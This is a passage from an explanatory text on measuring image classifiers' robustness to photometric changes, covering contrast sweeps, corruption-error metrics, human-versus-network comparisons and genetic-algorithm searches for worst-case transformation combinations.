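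The breaking point is the magnitude at which accuracy falls below some threshold $\tau$. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, set the threshold at 50% and drew a straight line between the two nearest measured levels. If accuracy crosses $\tau$ between $m_k$ and $m_{k+1}$, this gives

$$m^* = m_k + \frac{A(m_k) - \tau}{A(m_k) - A(m_{k+1})}\,(m_{k+1} - m_k).$$

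If a model gets 62% right at 5% contrast and 38% at 3%, its breaking point, where accuracy falls to 50%, is 4% contrast. This summary is useful because one can make a picture at exactly that setting and look at it. But a fixed threshold favours models with high clean accuracy. A model that starts at 94% can lose 44 points before it breaks, while one that starts at 84% can lose only 34. Setting the threshold at half of each model's clean accuracy would avoid this.

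The area under the curve, divided by the width of the range, is the average accuracy when every magnitude counts equally. In use, some magnitudes are more common than others. If level $m_k$ occurs with probability $p_k$, the expected accuracy is $\sum_k p_k A(m_k)$, and a sweep measures the $A(m_k)$ but not the $p_k$. If 80% of the pictures have a contrast factor of 1.0, 15% have 0.8, 4% have 0.6 and 1% have 0.4, the invented model A from the previous section gets 91.1% right and model B 87.6%. If all five levels are equally common, B is more accurate, as in that section. Finding out which ranking applies requires a survey of the pictures the system will receive.

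### Corruption error

The usual summary of a model's results on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built, is the corruption error from the previous section, with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, as the baseline. Each of the five severities has the same number of images, so if $E_s$ is the error rate of the model at severity $s$ and $E_s^{\text{base}}$ that of the baseline, the formula is

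$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{base}}}.$$

The sum over severities throws away the shape of the curve. Here are some invented error rates for one corruption, in percent:

| Severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 60 | 83 | 180 |
| Model Y | 27 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 180 |
| Baseline | 38 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 300 |

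Models X and Y both have a corruption error of 0.6. Model X is excellent up to severity 3, after which its accuracy drops sharply, while model Y is mediocre at every severity and barely gets worse. Model X is therefore the better choice for indoor use and model Y for fog, but the corruption error doesn't show this difference.

The sum also gives more weight to the strong settings. One can rewrite the formula as a weighted average of the five ratios,

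$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s\,\frac{E_s}{E_s^{\text{base}}}, \qquad w_s = \frac{E_s^{\text{base}}}{\sum_t E_t^{\text{base}}},$$

so each severity counts in proportion to how badly the baseline does on it. In the example, severity 5 has a weight of 0.27 and severity 1 a weight of 0.13. With equal weights, the averages would be 0.53 for X and 0.61 for Y.

A variant, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every severity. Model X then scores 140/110, or 1.27, and model Y 45/110, or 0.41. Y scores much better because its error rises little from its own starting point, but it is wrong on more than a quarter of the clean images. Printing the five error rates takes one line of a table and would spare readers from choosing between these ratios.

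### An early sweep of contrast

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran what they call the first large-scale evaluation of deep networks on natural images under different types and levels of distortion. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet: a version of AlexNet, a similar network called VGG-CNN-S, and the deeper VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The test set had 10 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They lowered the contrast by blending each image with a grey one, using factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also varied blur, noise and two kinds of file compression, each separately.

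All four networks lost accuracy quickly under blur and noise but were resilient to lower contrast. Dodge and Karam give the example of a photograph of a Persian cat, which the network still recognised at low contrast but labelled "toy poodle" with a little blur and "chow-chow" with a little noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90 (on pixel values from 0 to 255), average accuracy was below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged the pictures still easy for people to recognise. VGG-16 was the most resilient network under every distortion. For several individual pictures, they also found that the probability each network gave to the correct category fell as image quality fell. This probability can reveal damage before accuracy does, because it can drop substantially without changing the network's answer.

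"Resilient" here must mean that accuracy stays high for most of the range and drops only near 0, because at a blending factor of 0 every picture is the same grey rectangle and accuracy has to be at chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 categories. The drop would be between 0 and 0.2, where steps of 0.1 leave only one level. The comparison with noise is also loose, because a blending factor of 0.5 and a noise level of 50 are not necessarily equally severe. One way to compare them is to measure how much each lowers people's accuracy.

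### People and networks in the same sweep

In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues gave AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and people the same tests, using greyscale conversion, lower contrast, noise and a distortion that scrambles shapes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended this to twelve experiments with 82,880 human trials, and tested ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet.

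In each trial, a person in a dark room looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then saw a picture for 200 milliseconds. A patch of visual noise followed for another 200 milliseconds, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The noise was meant to limit how much the brain could keep processing the picture after it disappeared, since the networks pass each image through their layers only once. The networks sorted images into ImageNet's 1,000 finer categories, which include more than a hundred dog breeds, so Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities within each of the 16 categories and took the largest total as the answer.

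People remember pictures, so nobody saw the same one twice. A human curve therefore compares different pictures at different levels, without the advantage of pairing results for the same picture. In the contrast experiment, five people each saw 160 pictures per level, for a total of 800 per level. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, even before allowing for differences between people.

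For the contrast experiment they converted all the pictures to greyscale and computed, on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$v' = \frac{c}{100}\,v + \frac{1 - c/100}{2},$$

with $c$ at 1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30, 50 and 100%. Five of the eight levels are at 15% or below, where Dodge and Karam had only one (besides zero). The formula pulls pixel values towards middle grey, whereas Pillow's pulls them towards the picture's own mean. A dark picture with a mean of 0.2 has a mean of 0.47 at 10% contrast, so it becomes brighter as well as flatter. Geirhos and colleagues had removed the very bright and very dark pictures beforehand, about 5% of them, which keeps this side effect small but also means that the results apply to ordinary exposures.

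The table gives accuracy in percent from the 2017 experiments. The middle column comes from the noise experiment, in which all images had 30% contrast before noise was added, so the noise-free condition also serves as a contrast test.

| | 100% contrast | 30% contrast | 1% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84 | 70.0 | about 6 (chance) |
| GoogLeNet | 91 to 94 | 81.7 | about 6 (chance) |
| VGG-16 | 91 to 94 | 89.9 | 17.5 |
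| People | 91 to 94 | 80.5 | about 6 (chance) |

At 30% contrast, AlexNet lost about 14 points, GoogLeNet around 10 and VGG-16 only a few. People lost more than 10, though comparing people across experiments is riskier than comparing networks, because people took the two tests on separate days and most of the other pictures in the noise test were very hard. Below 30% contrast, accuracy fell faster for AlexNet and GoogLeNet than for people, but not for VGG-16. VGG-16 still did better than chance at 1% contrast, where an 8-bit picture has only four shades of grey. The comparison at that level is somewhat unfair to people, because a network receives the four shades as exact numbers, while a person has a fifth of a second to tell them apart on a screen.

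It is better to plot contrast on a logarithmic axis when measuring the area under these curves. Contrasts from 15% to 100% take up 86% of the width of a linear axis, compared with 41% of a logarithmic one. On a linear axis, the lower contrasts, where the networks differ most, therefore add little to the area.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks performed less well because nearly all their training pictures had full contrast. They also point to contrast gain control, by which human vision adjusts to the average contrast in each part of a scene. One remedy they propose is to normalise contrast before the image reaches the network or in its first layer. Per-image standardisation is a step of this kind, and it can make a contrast sweep show no effect.

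### A second variable in the contrast sweep

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether JPEG compression had affected their results. They had saved their altered pictures as JPEG files with default settings, which discards some information. When they ran the networks again on PNG files, which lose nothing apart from rounding, the results of the colour, noise and shape-scrambling experiments were much the same. In the contrast experiment, the networks did better with PNG on average. Three of the five human observers repeated the contrast experiment with PNG files and also improved, by 2.68 percentage points.

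This is probably because JPEG discards faint variation, and all the variation in a picture with 3% contrast is faint. So part of the apparent effect of low contrast came from combining it with compression. Separate sweeps of contrast and JPEG quality would not have uncovered this, however many levels they tested, because two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Dodge and Karam ran separate sweeps and found networks resilient to both.

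### Greyscale and false colour

The 2017 greyscale test had two conditions, with colour and without. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing colour lowered the three networks' accuracy by 4.81% on average, with a drop of more than 7% for AlexNet, and lowered people's accuracy by 1.88%. The loss was statistically significant for every network but not for people on average. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems because only three people took part, one of them an author, and each saw 640 pictures per condition. If the losses are percentage points and accuracy was near 90%, the standard error of the human loss is about 1 point, so the data are consistent with a true loss anywhere from zero to almost 4 points.

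The false-colour experiment of 2018 is the more elegant test of colour, designed to give every object the opposite colour without changing its luminance. Geirhos and colleagues measured their monitor's light output and converted each picture to a colour space modelled on the eye's receptors, with one channel for luminance and two for colour. They multiplied the two colour channels by −1 and converted the picture back. Clipping changed only 0.34% of pixel values, by about one step out of 255 on average. A photographic negative reverses light and dark as well as colour, so a failure on negatives could come from either change.

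People and networks did about equally well on false-colour and greyscale pictures, the two closest matches among the twelve experiments. People were ahead by a small margin on low contrast, phase noise (which shifts the phase of each frequency in the picture at random) and one other manipulation, and by a larger margin on the remaining tests. In the 2017 noise experiment, a moderate amount of noise lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1% for people and from 89.9% to 44.0% for VGG-16. The photometric changes were therefore among the mildest tests in the set, and a network could do well on all of them and still fail badly on noisy pictures.

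Equal accuracy does not imply equal behaviour, either. To see whether observers favoured certain answers, Geirhos and colleagues computed the entropy of their responses,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to category $i$. It is 4 bits for someone who uses all 16 categories equally and 1 bit for someone who alternates between two. As contrast fell, people went on spreading their answers over the categories, while the networks increasingly settled on a few. The difference remained when they compared people and networks at different contrast levels chosen so that both had the same accuracy. A sweep that records only the number of right answers would miss it, and it matters in practice, because a system that answers "dog" whenever it can't see is harder to spot than one whose errors are scattered.

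### Scoring networks against a human curve

Shen and colleagues aim to measure the gap between people and networks across the full range from an untouched picture to an unrecognisable one. They plot accuracy against visible change $\Delta_v$, the scale from the previous section, which is based on visual information fidelity (VIF).

To work out how much visual information survives, VIF treats the fine detail in a picture as a signal and the viewer's eye as a source of noise. In a version with just one piece of detail, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the signal, $n$ that of the eye's noise, $g$ the factor by which the alteration shrinks the detail and $d$ the variance of any noise it adds,

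$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2\sigma^2}{d + n}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)}.$$

If the signal is 100 times as strong as the eye's noise and the alteration adds no noise, a contrast factor of 0.6 gives a VIF of 0.78 and a visible change of 0.22, while a factor of 0.1 gives a visible change of 0.85. A factor of 1.4 takes VIF above 1, which counts as no change. A brightness factor shrinks detail as much as an equal contrast factor, because the two formulas differ only by a constant that has no effect on detail. On this scale, then, brightness and contrast factors of 0.6 produce the same amount of change, apart from rounding, even though a viewer would see that the first makes the picture dark and the second makes it flat.

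The scale relies on a model of human vision, so a picture that has lost little for people may have lost a lot for a network. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, look for a measure that follows the sensitivities of networks instead. They report that their metric correlates more strongly with network performance and can indicate, without training a new model for the task, how hard a set of images will be. That would suit someone who wants to predict failures. A scale built around human vision seems better for comparing people and networks, since it fixes how much a person could still see while the network is tested.

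Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They borrowed the 16 categories, the 200-millisecond display and the noise mask from Geirhos and colleagues, and admitted only people who passed a qualification test and some checks. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on altered pictures and 50,000 on originals. Shen and colleagues also tested 21 networks on 14 types of corruption, of which brightness, hue and saturation, and colour jitter (random changes to several colour properties at once) are photometric.

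Geirhos and colleagues avoided Mechanical Turk because they could not control display calibration or viewing angle there, although a large crowd gives a steadier average than five students in a dark room. This lack of control is a serious problem for photometric tests because every participant's screen has its own brightness, contrast and tint. Someone using a dim laptop in a sunny kitchen sees a darker image than the experimenter intended, and the recorded magnitude does not include the difference. The resulting curve shows how people perform on their own screens, which is worth knowing, but it makes the point at which human vision itself fails harder to locate.

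To compare the two curves, Shen and colleagues define two measures. Let $s_h(v)$ be human accuracy and $s_m(v)$ the model's accuracy at visible change $v$, with $R_h$ and $R_m$ for the areas under the two curves. The lead of people, $L_h$, is the area between the curves wherever people are ahead, and $L_m$ is the area wherever the model is ahead:

$$L_h = \int_0^1 \max(0,\ s_h(v) - s_m(v))\,dv, \qquad L_m = \int_0^1 \max(0,\ s_m(v) - s_h(v))\,dv.$$

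The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{L_h}{R_h}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{L_m}{R_m}.$$

An HMRI of 1 means that the model is at least as good as people at every degree of change. An MRSI of 0 means that it is never better. For a small example, cut the scale into five equal slices and suppose these accuracies, in percent:

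| Slice of $\Delta_v$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 93 | 90 | 80 | 30 | 77.6 |
| Model | 96 | 92 | 84 | 60 | 36 | 73.6 |

People lead by 1, 6 and 20 points in the middle three slices, an average of 5.4 over the whole scale. The model leads by 1 and 6 points at the ends, an average of 1.4. HMRI is therefore 0.93 and MRSI 0.02. The difference between the overall averages is 4 points because the two leads partly cancel. They also partly cancel in a corruption error with people as the baseline, and Shen and colleagues give this as their reason for inventing new measures.

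None of the tested networks matched human accuracy over the full range. People's accuracy declined slowly up to a turning point and then quickly. The gap between people and networks was widest for blur and smaller for brightness and colour, which agrees with what Geirhos and colleagues found in the laboratory with older networks. Under Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people only when $\Delta_v$ was above 0.85, where hardly anything is left to see.

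Shen and colleagues also apply both measures to consistency, the share of pictures for which the answer stays the same after the alteration, right or wrong, which can be calculated without labels. Under Gaussian noise, three networks reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency, and every network was more consistent than people when the change was small. The design of the experiment makes this result look less impressive. A network without randomness always gives the same answer for an untouched picture, so its consistency starts at 100%. Participants never saw the same picture twice, altered or not, so human consistency has to be calculated by comparing different people's answers. People disagree about difficult pictures even without any alteration, which lowers the human consistency figure, a problem the accuracy results do not have.

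Human data are expensive to collect, so Shen and colleagues checked whether data from one type of corruption could be used for another. The human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were those for five kinds of blur. Brightness, hue and saturation, and colour jitter each had a distinct curve, so human data for one photometric transformation can't be reused as the reference for the rest.

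### Models trained on web-scale data

The networks in the early sweeps were trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Many newer ones were trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including dim, faded and filtered ones, so one might expect photometric changes to be harmless.

The evidence so far suggests that training on more pictures isn't enough by itself to match people's accuracy. None of the networks tested by Shen and colleagues did so over the whole brightness range, although they included a small version of CLIP, the large self-supervised model DINOv2, and two networks from a project on training with a billion images. The three that came closest were DINOv2 and two DeiT models, a type of vision transformer. Shen and colleagues remark that these transformers did better even than models with additional training data. CLIP's result is harder to interpret because it chose its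 answers by matching each picture to the phrase "a picture of" with a category name. If that lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures, it also lowers the area under its curve, whether or not the model is sensitive to brightness.

The gains from Singhal and colleagues' repair method give an indirect estimate of the effect on CLIP. The method gained nearly 12% under the larger contrast changes and nearly 15% under the larger colour shifts. Unless it also helps on untouched pictures, it can only restore what the alteration took away, so CLIP was probably losing at least that much. The lower average gains suggest that milder changes reduced CLIP's performance much less, and that colour shifts reduced it more than contrast changes did at the settings tested. Geirhos and colleagues found colour changes nearly harmless, but they used greyscale and one fixed inversion of hue, which is a different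 test from a wide range of tints.

De Silva and colleagues (2026) tested two image-search models, Amazon's commercial Titan model and a large version of OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and this version was trained on the LAION-2B collection. Both models turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the search system returns the stored pictures whose embeddings are closest. The researchers altered query pictures from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the collection of March Networks, a surveillance equipment maker, and counted a failure whenever the system returned a picture from the wrong category.

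They also measured how far each alteration moved the embedding. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$, the cosine similarity

$$\cos\theta = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(T(x))}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(T(x))\rVert}$$

is 1 when the alteration leaves its direction unchanged. This is useful in a sweep because it can register a change long before the system returns a wrong picture. To judge whether the altered pictures still looked real, they had LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, score them on nine criteria such as consistent lighting. That is cheaper than asking people, but LLaVA is itself a vision model, and if a colour shift confuses it, the realism score will suffer for the wrong reason.

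Among the techniques that kept the pictures realistic, simulated weather and SaSPA, a method that generates new pictures, gave the highest failure rates and the most uncertain embeddings. Neither is a photometric adjustment. However, De Silva and colleagues tested each of the 50 techniques at only one severity, and they warn that the ranking may change at milder or stronger settings. A brightness change could appear harmless because both models are robust to it, or because the chosen factor was close to 1 (no change).

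None of these three studies measured how accuracy changes with the magnitude of solarisation, or of any photometric change in a multimodal language model that answers questions about pictures. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, so their curves are a poor guide to current systems. A sweep of 20 levels on 1,000 labelled pictures would take only 20,000 queries. The tester would have to fix the wording of the question and turn off random sampling, because otherwise the model could give different answers for the same picture.

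## Searching for the combinations that hurt a model most

Low contrast and JPEG compression can do more harm together than separate sweeps of each would suggest, and other combinations may behave the same way. Testing them all is hopeless, since Volpi and Murino's list alone yields 9.4 million triples. They therefore turned the task into a search. Let $\mathbb{T}_N$ be the set of all transformation tuples of length $N$, and $A(T)$, as before, the accuracy when every test image goes through the same $T$. The problem is

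$$\min_{T \in \mathbb{T}_N} A(T),$$

and the lowest value that a search finds is the model's worst-case accuracy.

The tester needs only black-box access, sending in images and reading the answers without seeing the model's weights, so the method can be used on commercial software. It also works for tasks other than classification, as long as there is a score between 0 and 1 to minimise, such as the share of pixels a model labels correctly in a street scene.

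### One change for all images, or one for each

Most attacks on vision models choose a different change for each image. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, did this with colour. They describe each pixel by its hue $H$ (a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation $S$ (how colourful it is) and its value $V$ (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). They then shift the hue of the whole picture by one amount and its saturation by another:

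$$H' = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \min(1, \max(0,\ S + \delta_S)), \qquad V' = V.$$

The aim is to change the model's answer with as small a saturation shift as possible. The search makes up to 1,000 random attempts per image. Each attempt draws the hue shift from the whole color wheel, but the range for the saturation shift starts at zero and widens by a thousandth per attempt, so milder shifts come first.

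On CIFAR-10, this search cut a VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first attempt, a random change of hue alone, was enough to fool the network on just over 14% of the images, so most of the drop came from repeated attempts. A network trained to withstand tiny worst-case changes to its pixels fared about as badly, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Hosseini and Poovendran also tried to make VGG16 give particular wrong answers and succeeded 35.4% of the time, which averages to about three of the nine wrong classes per image.

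For a given set of transformations, choosing separately for each image always does at least as much damage as one shared choice. If $a_i(T)$ is 1 when the model gets image $i$ right after transformation $T$, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_T a_i(T) \ \le\ \min_T \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(T),$$

where $n$ is the number of images. Take three pictures and three tints, each of which fools the model on a different picture. Picking the right tint for each picture brings accuracy to 0%, while any single tint leaves it at 67%. The first figure matters to someone who expects an opponent to doctor each upload. The second matters more for a distribution shift, such as a badly calibrated camera that tints everything it records.

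The inequality does not apply across two different sets of transformations. When Volpi and Murino ran Hosseini and Poovendran's code on their digit models, accuracy stayed at 97.9%, but a single triple from Volpi and Murino's own list, applied to every image, lowered it to 12.2%. Tinting a white digit on a black background leaves its shape clear, so choosing the tint freely for each image does little to lower accuracy.

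Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts also rearrange light and dark within a picture, because they hold $V$ fixed and $V$ is not lightness as people see it. For example, turning pure blue (0, 0, 255) into pure yellow (255, 255, 0) leaves $V$ at 255 but raises Pillow's grey value from 29 to 226. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people name objects by shape rather than colour, and that keeping $V$ fixed preserves the object's structure. But some of the damage may come from lightness rather than colour, since networks performed fairly well on the false-colour test of Geirhos and colleagues, which held luminance fixed.

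### Random search

The simpler of Volpi and Murino's two methods works like this:

1. Draw a tuple at random from $\mathbb{T}_N$, with the same probability for each.
2. Apply it to all the images and measure accuracy.
3. If the accuracy is the lowest so far, store it along with the tuple.
4. Repeat until $K$ tuples have had their turn.

For the digits, they drew 10,000 triples and tested each on 1,000 images. Most triples did little harm to the network, which had a clean accuracy of 99.3%, and severe drops were rare. These results are useful in their own right because they show how the model performs under an ordinary, unlucky combination of changes rather than the worst one.

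Random search also lets a tester estimate how many tuples could be worse than the worst one found. If a fraction $q$ of all tuples would push accuracy below some value, the probability that $K$ independent draws miss all of them is $(1-q)^K$. This equals 5% when $q$ is about $3/K$. After 10,000 draws, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 tuples, or about 2,800 of the 9.4 million triples, are worse than the worst one found. The claim holds only for that model, those images and that list of operations. A more sophisticated search doesn't support the same claim, because its draws depend on one another.

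### The genetic algorithm

The other method, which Volpi and Murino call evolution-based search, tries to turn tuples that already lower the model's accuracy into ones that lower it further. It starts with a population of $P$ random tuples and measures the accuracy under each. It then runs for $K$ generations, each with three steps.

**Selection.** The algorithm draws tuples from the population with probability proportional to $1/A(T)$, so more harmful tuples are more likely to have offspring. If four tuples reduce accuracy to 90%, 90%, 60% and 30%, their chances on each draw are about 15%, 15%, 23% and 46%. Selection only weakly favors harmful tuples at the start, when most tuples barely reduce accuracy. For example, a tuple that leaves accuracy at 95% is only 4% more likely to be picked than one that leaves it at 99%. The algorithm makes two selections of $P/2$ tuples each and pairs each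 tuple in one with a tuple in the other.

**Crossover** picks a random cut point for each pair of parents and swaps all the steps after it. With a cut after the first step, the parents (contrast 0.6, add 120 to red, solarise) and (brightness 1.4, greyscale, sharpness 0.6) produce the children (contrast 0.6, greyscale, sharpness 0.6) and (brightness 1.4, add 120 to red, solarise). If the cut falls after the last step, as it does for a third of the pairs when $N$ is 3, the children are copies of their parents.

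Mutation replaces each step of each child, with probability $\eta$, with a random entry from the list. Volpi and Murino set $\eta$ to 0.1, so about 27% of triples and 41% of five-step tuples get at least one random entry. Mutation can introduce operations and magnitudes that the population has lost or never had.

The algorithm then measures accuracy for the new population and starts again, keeping a record of the worst tuple it has seen. Since it evaluates $P$ tuples at the start and $P$ more in every generation, the cost is

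$$P(K+1)$$

evaluations. With $P = 10$ and $K = 99$, that makes 10 × 100 = 1,000 evaluations, or a million predictions on 1,000 digits. The random search used ten million.

On the digits, the genetic algorithm was clearly more efficient than random search. After about 30 generations, or 310 evaluations, its average result was already a lower accuracy than 99.9% of random triples produce. A random search of 310 draws has a 27% chance of finding a triple in that lowest 0.1%.

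### How far accuracy fell

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The digit figures are averages over six trained networks, the CIFAR-10 and street-scene figures over three, and the face figures over four samples of 1,000 photographs. When Volpi and Murino ran the genetic algorithm several times on the same model, they kept the lowest result. The last two columns count the tuples that each method tested.

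| Task | Steps | Clean | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Tuples, random | Tuples, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 3 | 99.3 | 16.0 ± 2.4 | 12.2 ± 2.8 | 10,000 | 6 × 1,000 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 94.6 | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 56.5 ± 14.9 | 1,000 | 3 × 1,010 |
| Street scenes (CamVid), pixels | 5 | 86.2 | 45.8 ± 2.7 | 31.1 ± 1.3 | 500 | 3 × 510 |
| Face detector | 3 | 87.8 | 78.9 ± 1.0 | 70.5 ± 6.9 | 15,000 | 6 × 1,010 |
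| Face detector | 5 | 87.8 | 51.6 ± 1.4 | 17.4 ± 13.4 | 15,000 | 6 × 1,010 |

The digit networks ended up close to the accuracy expected from guessing, about 10%. The result for faces is perhaps more striking, because the detector was widely used software rather than a small network trained for the experiment. However, every photograph contained a face, so "accuracy" is just the share of faces found, and a detector that reported a face everywhere would have scored 100%.

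The genetic algorithm did more damage than random search in every row. For digits and faces it did so with fewer tuples, which is convincing evidence in its favor. For CIFAR-10 and the street scenes, it tested about three times as many tuples as random search, so some of its lead there may come from testing more tuples.

All of these models date from 2019 or earlier, and most were trained on a single small data set, so the figures shouldn't be taken as the worst-case accuracy of a current model trained on web images.

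### Are the altered digits still digits?

A fall in accuracy to 12.2% indicates a fault in the model only if the digits remain legible. The search minimises accuracy without constraining legibility, so it may select transformations that make the digits unreadable.

Solarisation, which turns digits into outlines at nearly every threshold in the list, is the obvious suspect. Here is a row of pixels across one stroke, before and after Pillow's version with a threshold of 10:

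- before: 0, 60, 200, 255, 255, 180, 40, 0
- after: 0, 195, 55, 0, 0, 75, 215, 0

Only the grey edges remain visible after this operation, so a digit in pure black and white would have vanished. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the data set's home page, the original scans were pure black and white, and the grey levels come from smoothing when its makers resized them. The label therefore still applies only because resizing added grey edges.

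Solarisation combined with other steps can have opposite effects on different digits. Suppose a tuple applies a contrast factor of 0.6 and then solarises with a threshold of 10.5. In a thick digit with a mean grey of 33, the contrast step raises the background to 13, which is above the threshold, so solarisation turns it into 242. The stroke goes from 255 to 166 and then to 89. The result is something like a negative, with a dark digit on a nearly white background. In a thin digit with a mean of 20, the background only reaches 8, so solarisation leaves it unchanged, while the stroke ends up at 94, giving a grey digit on a nearly black background. People can read both versions, but a network trained only on white digits on black may well fail on the thick one.

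There is better evidence that the digits remained identifiable. Networks that Volpi and Murino trained on tuples of this kind scored between 97.7% and 97.9% under the worst tuples that the two searches found, so nearly all the digits must still have contained enough information to identify them. If the searches started afresh for each trained network, as they seem to have done, this evidence covers the whole run of random triples, not just a few bad ones.

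That mostly rules out the possibility that the search had erased the digits. It doesn't quite show that a person would give the same label, because a trained network can use differences of one or two grey levels that nobody can see. The faces have no such check because Volpi and Murino couldn't retrain the detector. The detector tended to fail on faces with damaged features, so the 17.4% probably reflects some faces that people would also miss.

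### Putting a limit into the search

One way to keep a search honest is to reject tuples that change the picture too much. Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, did this with a genetic algorithm that evolves sequences of distortions for street scenes. They require a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of at least 20 decibels, where

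$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

and MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and altered pixel values. Their score is mean intersection over union: the overlap between a predicted region and the true one, divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over the classes. The search brought it down to 6.4% at 24 decibels. The best of the gradient-based attacks that they used for comparison reached 8.5% at 21.8 decibels, with a slightly larger change to the picture. Some of the distortions were spatial, so the result isn't purely about photometric changes.

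The 20-decibel limit is explicit and easy to compute, but it suits photometric changes poorly. It allows a root-mean-square change of at most 25.5 per pixel value. Adding a constant to one colour channel passes up to about 44, while Volpi and Murino's wider range goes up to 120. Multiplying brightness by 0.6 fails on a bright picture whose values have a root mean square of 140 (13.2 decibels) but passes on a dark one where it is 50 (22.1 decibels). Yet both pictures lose the same proportion of their brightness, and people are more likely to lose sight of something in the dark one. Mzoughi and colleagues took the limit from earlier studies and chose it partly for its simplicity.

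*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that people easily spotted pictures altered by three recolouring methods. Its 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Pictures altered by Hosseini and Poovendran's method averaged −1.063, while the real ones shown alongside them averaged 0.921. Pictures altered by the other two methods, which are more elaborate, averaged about −1.68.

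Even with these ratings, the tests are valid, because a robustness test only needs the label to stay the same, and a blue dog is still a dog even if it looks obviously fake. But the ratings weaken the claim that the altered images look natural, and therefore weaken any argument that failing on them predicts failure on ordinary photographs.

The same study casts doubt on how damaging hue and saturation shifts are. Hosseini and Poovendran's figures imply that their method fooled VGG16 on 94% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. Fazlija and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes, using larger, correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, and it succeeded on 14.2%. Robust training alone can't explain the difference, since the robustly trained CIFAR-10 network did almost as badly as the ordinary one. The size and choice of images may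 matter more.

Automatic quality measures were poor substitutes for human ratings. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, the method with the lowest human rating came first. In a separate comparison of 15 measures that score an altered picture against its original, even the best rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated about 90% of the recoloured pictures negatively. The estimated cost for a full set of nearly 3,000 pictures was under $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people. The model could filter out blatantly unrealistic pictures during a search, but it rates realism, so someone would still have to check separately whether the label is still correct.

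### How much of the minimum is luck

Picking the lowest of many measurements favours those that are low by accident. The street-scene search is most exposed to this because it used only 30 pictures. If 500 tuples all had a true accuracy of 50% of pixels, and accuracy varied from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 10 points, each 30-picture average would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The lowest of 500 independent averages would then be around 44.5%. Using the same 30 pictures for every tuple makes the errors more alike, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

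Volpi and Murino point out that 30 images give 30 × 480 × 360 pixel predictions, or over five million. However, predictions for neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is much closer to 30 than to five million. The small sample could not explain a fall from 86.2% to 31.1%, but it could explain a difference of a few points between two models. A simple precaution is to search on one set of images and report the accuracy on another.

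The results also depend on luck in the search itself. The face detector shows this best because the same software was tested each time. With samples of 1,000 photographs, chance differences between samples should be only one or two points. Yet the genetic algorithm's results for five steps had a standard deviation of 13.4 points, even after taking the best of six runs for each sample. Most of that variation must come from whether a run happened to find a tuple that hurt the detector badly. Random search was far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but far less effective.

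For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of 14.9 points may reflect differences between the three networks, between runs, or both. The average of 56.5% has a standard error of 8.6 points, so another three networks could easily average 45% or 70%.

### What a worst-case score leaves out

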